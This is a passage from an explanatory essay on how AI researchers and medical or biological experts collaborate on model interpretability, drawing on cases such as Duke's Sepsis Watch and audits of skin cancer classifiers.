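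Mannitol would cause a less obvious problem. The developers kept no drugs as inputs, but they did keep serum osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood), which mannitol raises. A dose could therefore move the score up or down, depending on how osmolality had varied with DCI among the 143 training patients. The score might fall even if the drug had done nothing for the brain, or rise even if it had helped.

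When a clinician asks what happens if they "give", "stop" or "lower" something, the verb is a clue that the question is about the body. A model trained on correlations can't answer such a question without further evidence. Bienefeld and colleagues recommend causal models for these questions, though causal models need assumptions or experiments that an ordinary prediction model doesn't.

### Words with two meanings

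The word "explanation" caused much of the trouble in Zurich. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found no agreement on what an explanation is among 85 papers that tried to define explainability. They add that computer scientists tend to use "interpretability" for the connection between inputs and outputs, medical experts use words like "justification" and "comprehensibility" for what a user gets from a result, and people who work across medicine, ethics and law talk about "accountability" and "fairness".

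A familiar word with a second meaning is more dangerous than unfamiliar jargon, because people ask what jargon means but assume they understand the familiar word. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), Channing and Ghosh mention research on data practices that found this problem, "shared terms with nonshared meanings". Even "feature", a basic word in machine learning, can be an obstacle. *VBridge* (2021), which presents a tool that links a model's explanations to patients' records, identifies three main barriers to using machine learning in clinics: clinicians' unfamiliarity with features, missing context, and a lack of evidence from similar patients.

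The errors in this table are invented, but each is easy to make:

| Word | Common meaning in AI research | Common meaning in biology or medicine | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the inputs led to an output | Why a patient is ill or a cell behaves as it does | A report says that creatinine "explains" the high risk, so a doctor treats the kidneys to protect the brain. |
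| Feature | An input variable, or a pattern in a network's internal values | A visible or measurable characteristic of a disease | A clinician expects a list of symptoms and receives "variance of heart rate over six hours". |
| Validation | Scoring a model on data held back from training | Confirmation by an experiment or in an independent group of patients | A biologist orders materials to study a "validated" gene that nobody has tested in cells. |
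| Control | A baseline, such as an untrained copy of the model | Untreated or healthy samples that went through the same procedure | A biologist hears "we ran controls" and doesn't ask whether one laboratory handled all the healthy samples. |
| Significant | Often just large or important to the output | Unlikely to be due to chance, or large enough to matter to a patient | A gene with a high attribution becomes "significantly associated with survival", although nobody ran a statistical test. |
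| Mechanism | The computation inside a model that produces an output | The chain of physical causes in a cell or body | A team finds how a network detects a DNA pattern and announces a new mechanism of gene regulation. |
| Model | A trained mathematical function | Often an animal or cell line that stands in for a patient | A reader takes "it worked in three models" to mean three kinds of mice. |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | The share of people with a disease whom a test detects | A clinician reads "high sensitivity to age" and concludes that the test rarely misses older patients. |

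The simplest way to catch these errors is to replace the word with a description of what someone did. If "we validated the gene" becomes "the model still used this gene on patients we had held back from training", the biologist can see that nobody has done an experiment. Asking partners what they plan to do with a result also helps, because someone about to order materials has probably understood "validated" in the laboratory sense.

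### Different rewards

People who understand each other's words may still want different results. Channing and Ghosh argue that AI researchers usually define success as high accuracy on a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. Scientists also want to know why a prediction is right, which variables matter, and whether the finding will hold under new conditions. For example, a biologist studying protein stability wants to know which interactions between amino acids keep the protein folded, because that suggests which mutations to try. An AI researcher on the same project may be satisfied once the model has the best benchmark score.

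High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the mechanism. Channing and Ghosh describe a neural network that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's law, because the forces it predicted were wrong. That would be fine for someone who only needed to know where a planet will be next month, but not for a physicist who hoped to learn about gravity from the network.

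A benchmark may also measure a task that nobody benefits from automating. Räz and colleagues note that software can already detect blockages in the large arteries at the front of the brain very accurately. They think this saves a neuroradiologist no time, because someone still has to check the smaller branches and the arteries at the back.

The pace of publication makes these differences worse. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 about projects with hospitals, charities and public agencies. One said that doctoral students in AI see their peers publish three papers a year, while a student who tries to get a system into use may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. Another had hidden fieldwork inside a methods paper to get it published, and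 had put a lot of effort into "unnecessary methodological improvements" to satisfy reviewers. One of the paper's authors had added trivial theorems for the same reason. In an interpretability project, the equivalent would be inventing a new attribution method when an old one would have answered the biologist's question.

The domain partners have their own constraints. A biologist may need months to test a single prediction, and AI conference deadlines don't allow for that. For staff at a partner organisation, the project may be unpaid extra work. One interviewee waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found a partner at another hospital and applied for a grant with them within three months.

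Preparing data is slow too, and Channing and Ghosh argue that universities give too little credit for it when they hire and promote people. They cite an effort to harmonise nine files from a cancer imaging archive, which took 329.5 hours over six months and found only 41 fields shared by three or more files. This matters for interpretability because the person who did such work often knows which hospital used which scanner, and can tell when a model has learned to recognise the scanner instead of the tumour. If the project gives that person no credit, they may leave before they can point this out.

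Team members can find out whether their fields reward different things by asking one another, "If the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87 and nothing else changed, would you be pleased?" An AI researcher with a conference deadline might say yes, while a biologist might ask what the team had learned.

Channing and Ghosh argue from examples and don't measure how often these conflicts happen. Majumdar and colleagues' first-hand accounts come mostly from AI researchers at universities in richer countries, so the partners' motives are reported secondhand. Those projects served communities with few resources. A large research hospital probably has more money and staff, though its AI collaborators submit to the same conferences.

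### Distrust and lack of influence

Partners who are rewarded for different things can become suspicious of each other. One of Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees said that organisations distrust researchers because "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". Both sides can also feel resentment. *A field guide to cultivating computational biology* (2021) warns that biologists don't like to be seen as "just" a pair of hands that produced the data, nor computational researchers as "just" running the numbers.

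Partners also lose trust when they can't influence a model. *SLInterpreter* (2024) reports interviews with experts on synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both. Such pairs are useful in cancer research because a drug that blocks one gene may kill only the tumour cells that have already lost the other. AI models can predict many pairs, but laboratories can't test them all. The experts usually received a finished list and had to accept or reject each prediction, with little evidence to help them choose and no way to contribute what they knew. One said this kept eroding their trust in AI.

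Giving people control over a system can matter even if they later stop using the controls. One partner organisation in Majumdar and colleagues' interviews asked for an elaborate interface that gave it control over the system. Once its staff trusted the output, they no longer needed most of the controls, but the researcher believed they would never have adopted the system without them.

Distrust is hard to notice because a partner who has given up may stop objecting. When meetings become smoother, an AI researcher should check when a partner's comment last changed the analysis. If nobody can remember, the partner may have decided that commenting is pointless.

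### Trading zones

Most of the people Mao and colleagues interviewed said common ground was their main difficulty. Historians and sociologists of science have studied how groups work together with very little of it.

In *Trading Zone*, Galison starts from anthropologists' observation that two peoples can trade goods even if they disagree about what the goods mean, as long as they agree on the rules of exchange. They often develop a contact language, which may begin as a few words of jargon, grow into a simple language called a pidgin, and eventually become a creole rich enough for poetry. A trading zone is the partly physical, partly symbolic place where such groups coordinate what they do and believe.

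Galison's main example is the radar laboratory at MIT during the Second World War. Microwaves have wavelengths about as long as ordinary electrical components, so engineers' usual circuit calculations failed. The physicist Julian Schwinger could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations, but engineers needed something they could use every day. Schwinger gradually adopted their habit of drawing "equivalent circuits", in which a few imaginary standard components stand for a complicated device and behave the same way where it connects to the rest of the system. The engineers could then calculate without solving Maxwell's equations each time. Galison stresses that the two groups remained physicists and engineers, and that they had created a limited new language good enough for building radar rather than translated physics into engineering.

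*It is there, and you need it, so why do you not use it?* (2024) describes a similar case on a smaller scale, in which chemists and AI developers met every week to design software together. "We were speaking in chemistry, and they were speaking in AI," one chemist recalled, and the meetings often made little progress. They needed someone with both backgrounds to translate. After about three months, they were communicating much better, helped by a shared goal. On Galison's account, the two groups needed enough shared language to agree on what the software should do, but didn't have to learn each other's fields.

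This is only one chemist's recollection, and it doesn't establish what changed during those three months. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, complain that people often use "trading zone" in a "lite" way, as if the term explained how groups overcome a language barrier. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, reserve it for cases with a real translation problem and call the rest ordinary trade. A biologist who sends samples to a sequencing service and gets a standard file back is probably just trading. Collins, Evans and Gorman also point out that a new shared language, such as the one that became biochemistry, is only one of several ways to solve a translation problem.

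### Boundary objects

Groups can also coordinate through something each uses differently. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to understand how the environment shapes where species live. He relied on amateur collectors who enjoyed camping, trappers who wanted money, a wealthy patron who wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and a university that wanted prestige. They could work together without agreeing on a theory of evolution.

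Star and Griesemer call the things that held this work together boundary objects. These are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its needs, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but were filled with ecological zones. Star and Griesemer describe four types:

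- Repositories are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group takes what it needs.
- Ideal types are simplified descriptions, such as a species, that are vague enough to work in many places.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents, like the maps of California.
- Standardised forms are fixed ways of recording information, such as the sheet on which collectors noted where and when they caught an animal.

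The Zurich prototype partly succeeded as a boundary object. Developers could use the risk curve to follow the model's output over time, and the physician used it to find 30 November and ask what had happened to the patient. The heat map worked only for developers, because clinicians couldn't connect its rows to anything they did on the ward, and the information that would have helped was in the separate patient record.

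Bienefeld and colleagues suggest using the Glasgow Coma Scale to bring examination findings into such systems. Staff already use it to score a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. The scale is a standardised form in Star and Griesemer's sense, because a nurse can use the score to judge whether a patient is getting worse, and a developer can use it as an input. The score would not have captured everything clinicians wanted to record, such as which arm had become weak.

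A screen isn't a boundary object just because everyone can interpret it in their own way. *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, a later paper about the concept, argues that many people have focused on this flexibility and neglected how groups move back and forth between a loose common version and their own more detailed ones. In Zurich, that would mean clinicians could add findings to their version of the patient's timeline, and developers could then use those findings to revise the model. The resident who asked for an input field was asking for roughly this.

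### Interactional expertise

Sometimes a person connects the two groups. Harry Collins, a sociologist, began spending long periods with gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade he could join in their technical discussions, though he could not have built their instruments. In 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO observatory, about whether tests on a 40-metre instrument had taught physicists enough about noise to build detectors 4 kilometres long. When Barish said that a longer instrument would gain sensitivity from its length alone, Collins supplied the comparison, 40 metres to 4,000.

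Collins and Evans call this ability interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. People acquire it by spending a long time talking with practitioners, because a field's language includes unspoken judgements that a glossary leaves out. Collins and Evans propose that someone could learn to talk about a field as well as any practitioner without ever practising it, though they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

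AI projects seem to benefit from people who can understand what an algorithm does and explain it to colleagues whose work they also know, even if they couldn't build it themselves. One researcher whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed found it very easy to talk to people inside a partner organisation who had training in economics, game theory or probability. These people then promoted the system to their colleagues.

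*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025), a study of papers related to the protein structure predictor AlphaFold, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Of 7,123 biomedical researchers, 592 had worked with computer scientists. Among those 592, 45.10% had substantial knowledge of computer science, compared with 16.86% of those who worked without computer scientists. This was contrary to the study's expectation that the collaborators would be people who lacked computing knowledge. Knowing the field's language may make collaboration easier, but people with computing backgrounds may also know more computer scientists.

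Many physicians would like to learn more of the language. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite figures showing that 84% consider proper training in AI tools important for adopting them, while only 12% of clinicians report using such tools to help with diagnosis. If Collins and Evans are right, a short course will teach vocabulary, but fluency takes much longer. AI researchers can test their fluency by listing the objections they expect from a biologist before presenting a new finding. If the biologist keeps raising objections that aren't on the list, the researcher needs more time in the biologist's laboratory meetings. Even a researcher who predicts every objection can't replace the biologist, because people can't learn to perform an experiment through conversation alone, even if they learn to understand it.

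## Arranging the team and its routine

AI researchers learn how biologists and clinicians think mainly by spending time with them, so a project has to bring the two groups together regularly. Whether they meet regularly depends largely on practical matters, such as who employs whom, who holds the data and who pays.

### Five ways to set up a team

In a joint project, a computational group and a laboratory or hospital keep their own staff and work on a shared question. The laboratories that built BPNet, a neural network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, worked this way. So did the clinicians, statisticians and engineers at Duke University's health system in North Carolina who built Sepsis Watch, a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020)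 estimate that the effort took about 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

An interpretability company can instead bring its methods to an organisation that has the data. Goodfire works with Mayo Clinic on genomics models, which led to a tool for assessing genetic variants, and with the biotech firm Prima Mente on DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease. The work with Mayo Clinic follows the hospital's data rules. The hospital also has a financial interest in the technology, so both partners gain if the technology looks successful, which is a good reason to have someone else check the results.

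Some AI teams employ domain scientists. Biohub's *AI has entered the biology chat* is an interview with two builders of TranscriptFormer, a model trained on gene activity in cells from 12 species. James Pearce, an AI researcher, builds and trains models, while Sara Simmonds, a computational biologist, helps collect and process the data and evaluate what the model can do. They met often early on, while the team was deciding which data would be most meaningful. The interview is about building a model, but someone who helped choose the data is also well placed to recognise an artifact in what the model learned.

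Occasionally one person has both kinds of training. Mark Sendak, who helped build Sepsis Watch, is a physician and a data science lead, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. A team can also consult an expert panel at set points, as Google researchers did to interpret the visual patterns that medical image models had learned.

There seems to be no study that compares these arrangements directly, so the table relies on judgement as well as on the examples.

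| Arrangement | Main cost | Good at | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Staff time on both sides | Following a finding through to an experiment or a change in care | Deadlines clash, and one side waits for the other |
| Company with a hospital or biotech firm | Fees or a share of revenue, and legal work on data | Applying specialist methods to data that outsiders can't get | Both partners have a stake in a positive result |
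| Domain scientists inside an AI team | Permanent salaries | Catching bad data and unrealistic tests early | The scientists lose touch with the laboratory or stop challenging their colleagues |
| One person trained in both fields | Many years of training | Fast decisions with little need for translation | Nobody checks that person's judgement, and the project stalls if they leave |
| Expert panel | A few hours or days of each expert's time | A fresh opinion from people who didn't build the model | The panel arrives too late to change the question |

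Teams can combine these arrangements. Sepsis Watch was a joint project with a physician who knew data science, and an outside board of clinical researchers and a senior nurse monitored its safety.

### Sepsis Watch: building trust without explanations

Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can cause organs to fail. At Duke, about one in five patients admitted to hospital develops it, and about one in ten of those dies during the stay. An earlier alert had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the hospital built a replacement that clinicians would use, but did not try to explain the new system's scores.

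Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical history, vital signs, test results and treatments. If the risk is above 60%, the patient appears in red on a tablet carried by a nurse from the rapid response team, who normally attends to deteriorating patients across the hospital. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. Only about 20% of the patients above this threshold turn out to have sepsis, so the physician has to judge each case.

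The team had several reasons to leave the model unexplained. Doctors treat sepsis largely the same way whatever the cause, so knowing why the score was high would rarely have changed what they did. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis. Clinical leaders cared most about avoiding false alarms and were willing to give up interpretability to do so. Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a blood test, which doctors use because they know how often it is wrong, even if they don't know exactly how the laboratory produces the result.

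The team tried to earn trust in other ways. Clinicians chose the model's inputs and reviewed patients' charts to set the alert threshold. For three months before the launch, the system ran on live data without nurses acting on its results, and clinical leaders checked 50 high-risk cases. The team showed managers statistics and frontline staff individual cases, including ones the model had got wrong. A one-page sheet modelled on a drug label listed the model's accuracy, warned against using it in intensive care and stated that its scores come without reasons. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed turning the system off if care didn't improve.

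Before Sepsis Watch, rapid response nurses had little contact with emergency physicians. In the four weeks before the system launched in November 2018, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships and communication channels between the two groups. Nurses and physicians who had helped design the system promoted it to their colleagues, while the lead statisticians mostly stayed away from frontline staff.

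The system remained in use throughout the six-month pilot, and in June 2019 Duke extended it to two community hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system and found that it also performed well there, with AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

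The evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care is weaker. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* credits the system with doubling the share of patients who got the recommended treatment within three hours. But Sendak and colleagues give a baseline of 51% for three of the main steps (antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture). That share could not have doubled, so the two figures must measure different things. The nurses also received training on sepsis before the launch, which could have improved treatment even without the model. Neither Duke paper reports whether fewer patients died.

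Some doctors still asked why the system had flagged a patient. The nurse Dina Sarro recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Nurses began opening a patient's chart before phoning a doctor so that they could describe the whole case. The nurse, rather than a screen, then gave doctors the clinical plausibility that the Zurich clinicians had also wanted.

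Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this kind of effort repair work, because someone had to mend the working relationships that the new system had disrupted. Nurses timed their calls for when a doctor was likely to be receptive and sometimes discussed several patients in one call. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that this was emotionally tiring and affected the nurses' well-being. Some of the burden that the team avoided by not explaining the model fell on the nurses.

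Another sepsis system, TREWS, does show clinicians a list of reasons for each alert. In a two-year study at five Johns Hopkins sites, staff evaluated 89% of its alerts, and Scientific American reports an 18% reduction in sepsis deaths in hospital. TREWS also produced far fewer false alarms than older systems, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. Finding out would require comparing TREWS with a version that hides them.

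### What Duke did not learn

Sepsis Watch taught doctors nothing new about what causes sepsis, and Sendak and colleagues list among their study's limitations that it offers no insight into the predictors of sepsis or directions for future research. That is acceptable to a hospital that wants to treat patients sooner, but a biologist studying how sepsis develops would have gained almost nothing from those 8,000 hours.

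Explaining the model might not have helped the biologist much either. Its inputs include whether staff have given antibiotics or measured lactate, a substance that often rises in severe sepsis. Doctors tend to do these things when they already suspect sepsis, so a high score can partly reflect their suspicion. The biologist would learn little about the disease from an attribution that ranked "lactate measured" highest. It could still help in an audit, because an alert is less useful if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

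Relationships and workflow can therefore replace an explanation when a person checks every alert and the treatment doesn't depend on the reason for it, but not in a discovery project, where the team also has to judge whether its explanation is right. To do that, the team needs the same close contact with people who know the data.

### A working routine

Some of Duke's habits carry over to interpretability projects. Other habits come from the British Columbia Cancer Registry, where a team has spent four years using language models to classify pathology reports and extract information from them. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes the lessons from that work. The people who built the systems wrote both accounts, and neither account compares teams that followed a routine with teams that didn't. They can therefore show only that a step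 revealed a problem or was workable in a real project.

The AI researcher should start by watching the partner work. At Duke, an anthropologist with separate funding observed clinical practice for more than 30 hours, conducted 27 interviews, and documented the nurses' habit of checking charts before calling, which the designers had not planned. This is reasonable evidence that researchers can learn things from observation that they would miss in design meetings. In a laboratory, the researcher might follow one sample from the freezer to the data file and note every point where two batches could be treated differently.

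Watching also shows what takes up the partner's time. Gondara and colleagues give an invented example in which registry staff read 1,400 reports at a minute each to find the 1,000 that matter. A better model cuts the pile to 1,100 and highlights the sentences behind each decision, so staff need only 30 seconds per report. The total falls from 1,400 minutes to 550. The improved accuracy saves 300 minutes, and the highlighting, a simple kind of explanation, saves another 550, which an AI researcher who looked only at the error rate would miss.

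Before anyone shares data, the partners should agree on authorship, access and money. Duke Health paid for Sepsis Watch, but outside foundations funded the anthropologist's evaluation, and that separate funding made it easier to report problems. For an interpretability project, the agreement should state who can see the raw data, whether the AI group may publish if the partner dislikes the result, and whether preparing samples earns authorship. If the model identifies 20 candidate genes and the laboratory can afford to test only five, the agreement should also settle who chooses the five and who pays. This recommendation is based on practical advice and researchers' complaints about projects without such agreements, not on a test of the agreements themselves.

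The team then writes a shared data dictionary, which lists what each variable means, who recorded it, in what units, and why it might be missing. At Duke, clinical experts specified and reviewed every data element in the model. An entry for lactate might say that it is measured when a doctor suspects serious illness, so a missing value usually means that no doctor did. Without this note, an AI researcher might fill in the missing values with the average and later be puzzled by what the model had learned.

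The registry team recommends writing a code book with rules and examples for labelling reports. Several people label the same small set of reports, compare their answers and revise the rules wherever they disagree. Writing the code book is one of the easier steps to check, because a team can measure whether agreement improves after each revision.

The partner should then write down predictions before anyone looks inside the model. Suppose a model has 60 inputs, and a doctor lists the ten that should matter most. Four of them are in the model's top ten. If the model had ranked its inputs at random, an average of 1.7 would overlap, and four or more would overlap about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the doctor and the model agree, and the team can investigate the other six inputs. If the doctor had seen the model's list first, they could probably have thought of a reason for eight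 of the ten, and the team would have learned very little.

Duke's trial registration is the closest parallel to written predictions in these projects, since the team specified the outcomes and set targets before seeing the results. However, it covered the effect on care, not the inside of a model. The case for written predictions in interpretability rests on the general problem of hindsight and on attribution methods producing a ranking even for an untrained network.

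Once there are results, the team should meet regularly to look at raw examples, such as patient charts, microscope images or DNA sequences, as well as averages. Duke's governance committee met monthly to discuss individual cases of missed diagnosis or failed treatment, and passed the lessons on to emergency physicians. The registry team recommends reviewing the cases a model gets wrong, because some turn out to be labelling mistakes. It also advises auditing deployed models about every six months, since clinical practice and reporting standards change. Explanations can go out of date for the same reasons.

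A decision log can be a shared document that lists each decision, its date, the reason for it and who made it. It matters most when the question changes, as it often did in the projects that Mao and colleagues studied. For example, if the team excludes a batch of samples in March and finds a striking pattern in June, anyone can check in the log whether the team excluded the samples before seeing the pattern. The registry team keeps a similar document for labelling and adds difficult cases as they arise. The advice to keep a log is sensible and takes little effort to follow, though the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

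Gondara and colleagues suggest that a new partnership start with a small project that is likely to succeed, because the first projects need the most training and preparation and people may doubt that they are worthwhile. They also found that domain experts often feel they know too little about AI to take part. In their experience, letting these experts learn by taking part takes time but improves communication in the long run.

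### Language models as go-betweens

A team without anyone trained in both fields might ask a language model to translate. The head of FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory, argues in Timmerman Report's *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology* that language models suit biology especially well because many discoveries don't fit the fixed inputs and outputs of a protein or cell model. One example is the discovery that an RNA molecule helps mice learn by changing how DNA folds in their neurons. Ordinary language can express this, and a language model can connect it with other findings. FutureHouse builds systems based on language models, so it has an interest in the argument.

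In *DeepConnect*, Feng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to help researchers find and approach partners in other fields. The user describes a goal, and the model splits it into up to five tasks that specialists would recognise. The tool then searches a database of publications, ranks researchers for each task, and shows which technical terms the two fields share. The user can also rehearse a conversation with a simulated researcher, which the model bases on the real person's papers.

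In one case, an engineer had built a robotic glove to detect what its wearer wanted to grasp, but its sensor data were noisy. The engineer was looking for a deep learning expert. The comparison of terms showed that the expert's field used computer vision words such as "segmentation" and "pose estimation", which gave the engineer the idea of adding a small camera to the glove. The simulated expert approved, but the study doesn't report what the real one thought.

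Twelve researchers tried the tool in sessions of about an hour. They rated it 4.67 out of 5 for preparing them for real conversations and 4.25, its lowest score, for translating their goals into tasks. Several first tested the simulation on researchers they already knew, which is a sensible check. One medical researcher noticed that the tool favoured AI specialists who had worked in medicine over purely theoretical ones, and expected this to make communication easier.

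These ratings measure how people felt straight after using the tool. Feng and colleagues didn't follow any of the partnerships, so the study can't show whether the tool led to better collaborations or to more of them. They also didn't compare the tool with an hour spent talking to a colleague from the other field. DeepConnect used GPT-5.1, and newer models may translate more accurately, but that wouldn't answer either question. Publications are also an incomplete guide to what a person knows. They rarely include failed experiments, which a biologist might bring up within minutes of hearing an AI researcher's plan.

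Another danger is that a translation can read well and still preserve a misunderstanding. For example, it could call a gene "validated" in a way that implies an experiment no one ran. Gondara and colleagues suggest limiting errors in medical summaries by having the model select sentences from a document instead of writing new ones. A team could do something similar by asking for the original sentence next to each translation. The partner can then explain in their own words what they think the team did, and the AI researcher can correct them before anyone orders materials. The team should also check the privacy rules before pasting patient data into a model that runs on someone else's servers.

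## Having experts read what a model has learned

Interpretability methods produce scores, altered images or lists of examples that activate a feature. An expert then has to describe this output, for example as "the mole gets darker" or "these proteins all bind zinc". Experts are good at finding and explaining patterns, so they may give a convincing description of something the model has not learned. Two large studies of medical images, one on skin cancer and one on eyes and chest X-rays, offer ways to reduce this risk.

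### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Melanoma is the deadliest form of skin cancer, and several harmless growths look like it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that score photographs of skin growths for signs of cancer:

- DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model.
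- ModelDerm is an academic model whose later version has European approval.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

The audit used 889 ordinary clinical photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in all. Each generator receives a real image and a target score. It is trained to produce a new image that looks real, that the classifier gives the target score, and that the generator can turn back into something close to the original.

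The generator made two counterfactual images from each photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two images with each other, not with the original. A generator can leave traces, such as slightly smoothed skin, and comparing a generated image with a real one would mix these traces with the changes that affect the classifier.

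A generator may also change things that the classifier ignores. If melanoma photographs often include a ruler, for example, a generator might add one to make an image look more like a typical melanoma photograph. To test for this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without added marks, and trained generators on images in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The classifier had not been trained on images with the dot, so it was unlikely to depend on it. The standard technique, which trains a generator to make images that resemble real images with the same prediction, altered the dot anyway, which could have misled an auditor. When DeGrave and colleagues required the images only to resemble real images in general, the generator no longer altered the dot.

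A pair passed screening only if the classifier put its two images on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist, working separately, saw artifacts in them. A photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, which made the classifiers easier to compare. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, which gave 960 pairs.

Two board-certified dermatologists then examined the pairs independently. A program randomized the order of the pairs and the side on which the malignant version appeared, and the dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded each difference and its direction. For the first 100 pairs, they typed the differences in their own words. The team merged synonyms, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into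 a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still type something new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

### Medical signs and shortcuts

Darker pigment in the growth was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. It nearly always went with a higher malignancy score, and dermatologists also associate it with malignancy. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it was not trained on. Other medically sensible signs included irregular pigment networks, more colours and, mostly for SIIM-ISIC, a bluish-white veil over the growth.

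The classifiers also responded to signs in the surrounding skin, though the researchers found no literature establishing that dermatologists look for them. Hair usually went with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Prominent skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict a benign growth. Pinker skin raised the scores of some classifiers and lowered those of others, and the dermatologists noted it in at least 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs. It is hard to say whether a classifier should use some of these signs. Brown spots near a growth, for example, may reflect years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them.

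The most worrying sign was darker surrounding skin, which consistently accompanied malignant predictions. It was the second most common difference in clinical photographs and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. A generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so the pairs can't show which one the classifiers respond to. Either would be a problem, since many cameras reproduce the colour of dark skin less accurately.

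DeGrave and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when agreement is worse than chance. The dermatologists and the classifiers generally agreed on which image of a pair looked more malignant. The exception was again ModelDerm, whose kappa was negative on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, although other classifiers were more accurate at finding cancer. The paper does not report how often the two dermatologists agreed with each other, which would help show whether a third dermatologist would have described the images the same way.

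In a follow-up test, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. A program can change colour by an exact amount, whereas nobody can reliably add an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else. A pink tint lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. The largest change from any colour shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is good evidence that these classifiers use colour. It also suggests that the pinkness reflects lighting or camera settings rather than inflamed skin, because the program tinted the whole image evenly.

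### Why saliency maps would have missed this

The most common way to explain an image model is a saliency map, which uses attribution to highlight the regions that contributed most to the output. DeGrave and colleagues made three kinds of saliency map for the SIIM-ISIC classifier and learned only that it may focus on the growth, though perhaps not always.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features in those parts matter. A growth's darkness, number of colours and bluish veil all occupy the same pixels, so a highlight over the growth could reflect any of them. A pink tint covers the whole photograph, so no region stands out. The computer scientist Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps are sufficient for many uses but can't capture the overlapping textures and tones that matter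 in dermatology. The maps are more useful when a model relies on something small in an unexpected place, such as a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray.

### Google's panel

The dermatologists' descriptions say what changed in an image but not why such a change would help a classifier. Answering that often requires someone who knows how the data came about. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, made this the last of four stages:

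1. Train a classifier and check that it is accurate.
2. Train a generator, called StylEx, that rebuilds images in a way that preserves the classifier's predictions.
3. Search the generator's internal settings for those that most affect the predictions.
4. Show a panel of experts what happens to images when one of these settings changes.

In the third stage, a program moved each of about 3,900 settings up and down in 1,000 images. It kept a setting if the prediction changed by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, in roughly 10% or more of the images. This left 42 attributes across all tasks. Changing one setting at a time helps avoid a problem in the dermatology audit, where a striking difference within a pair could hide a subtler one. However, the generator works best on standardised images such as X-rays, and Lang and colleagues expect it to struggle with the varied backgrounds and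 lighting in skin photographs.

The team applied the method to eight tasks. Classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye to predict cataracts, high blood sugar and low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They used photographs of the retina to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure, and chest X-rays to predict whether the image was abnormal and whether the patient identified as Black.

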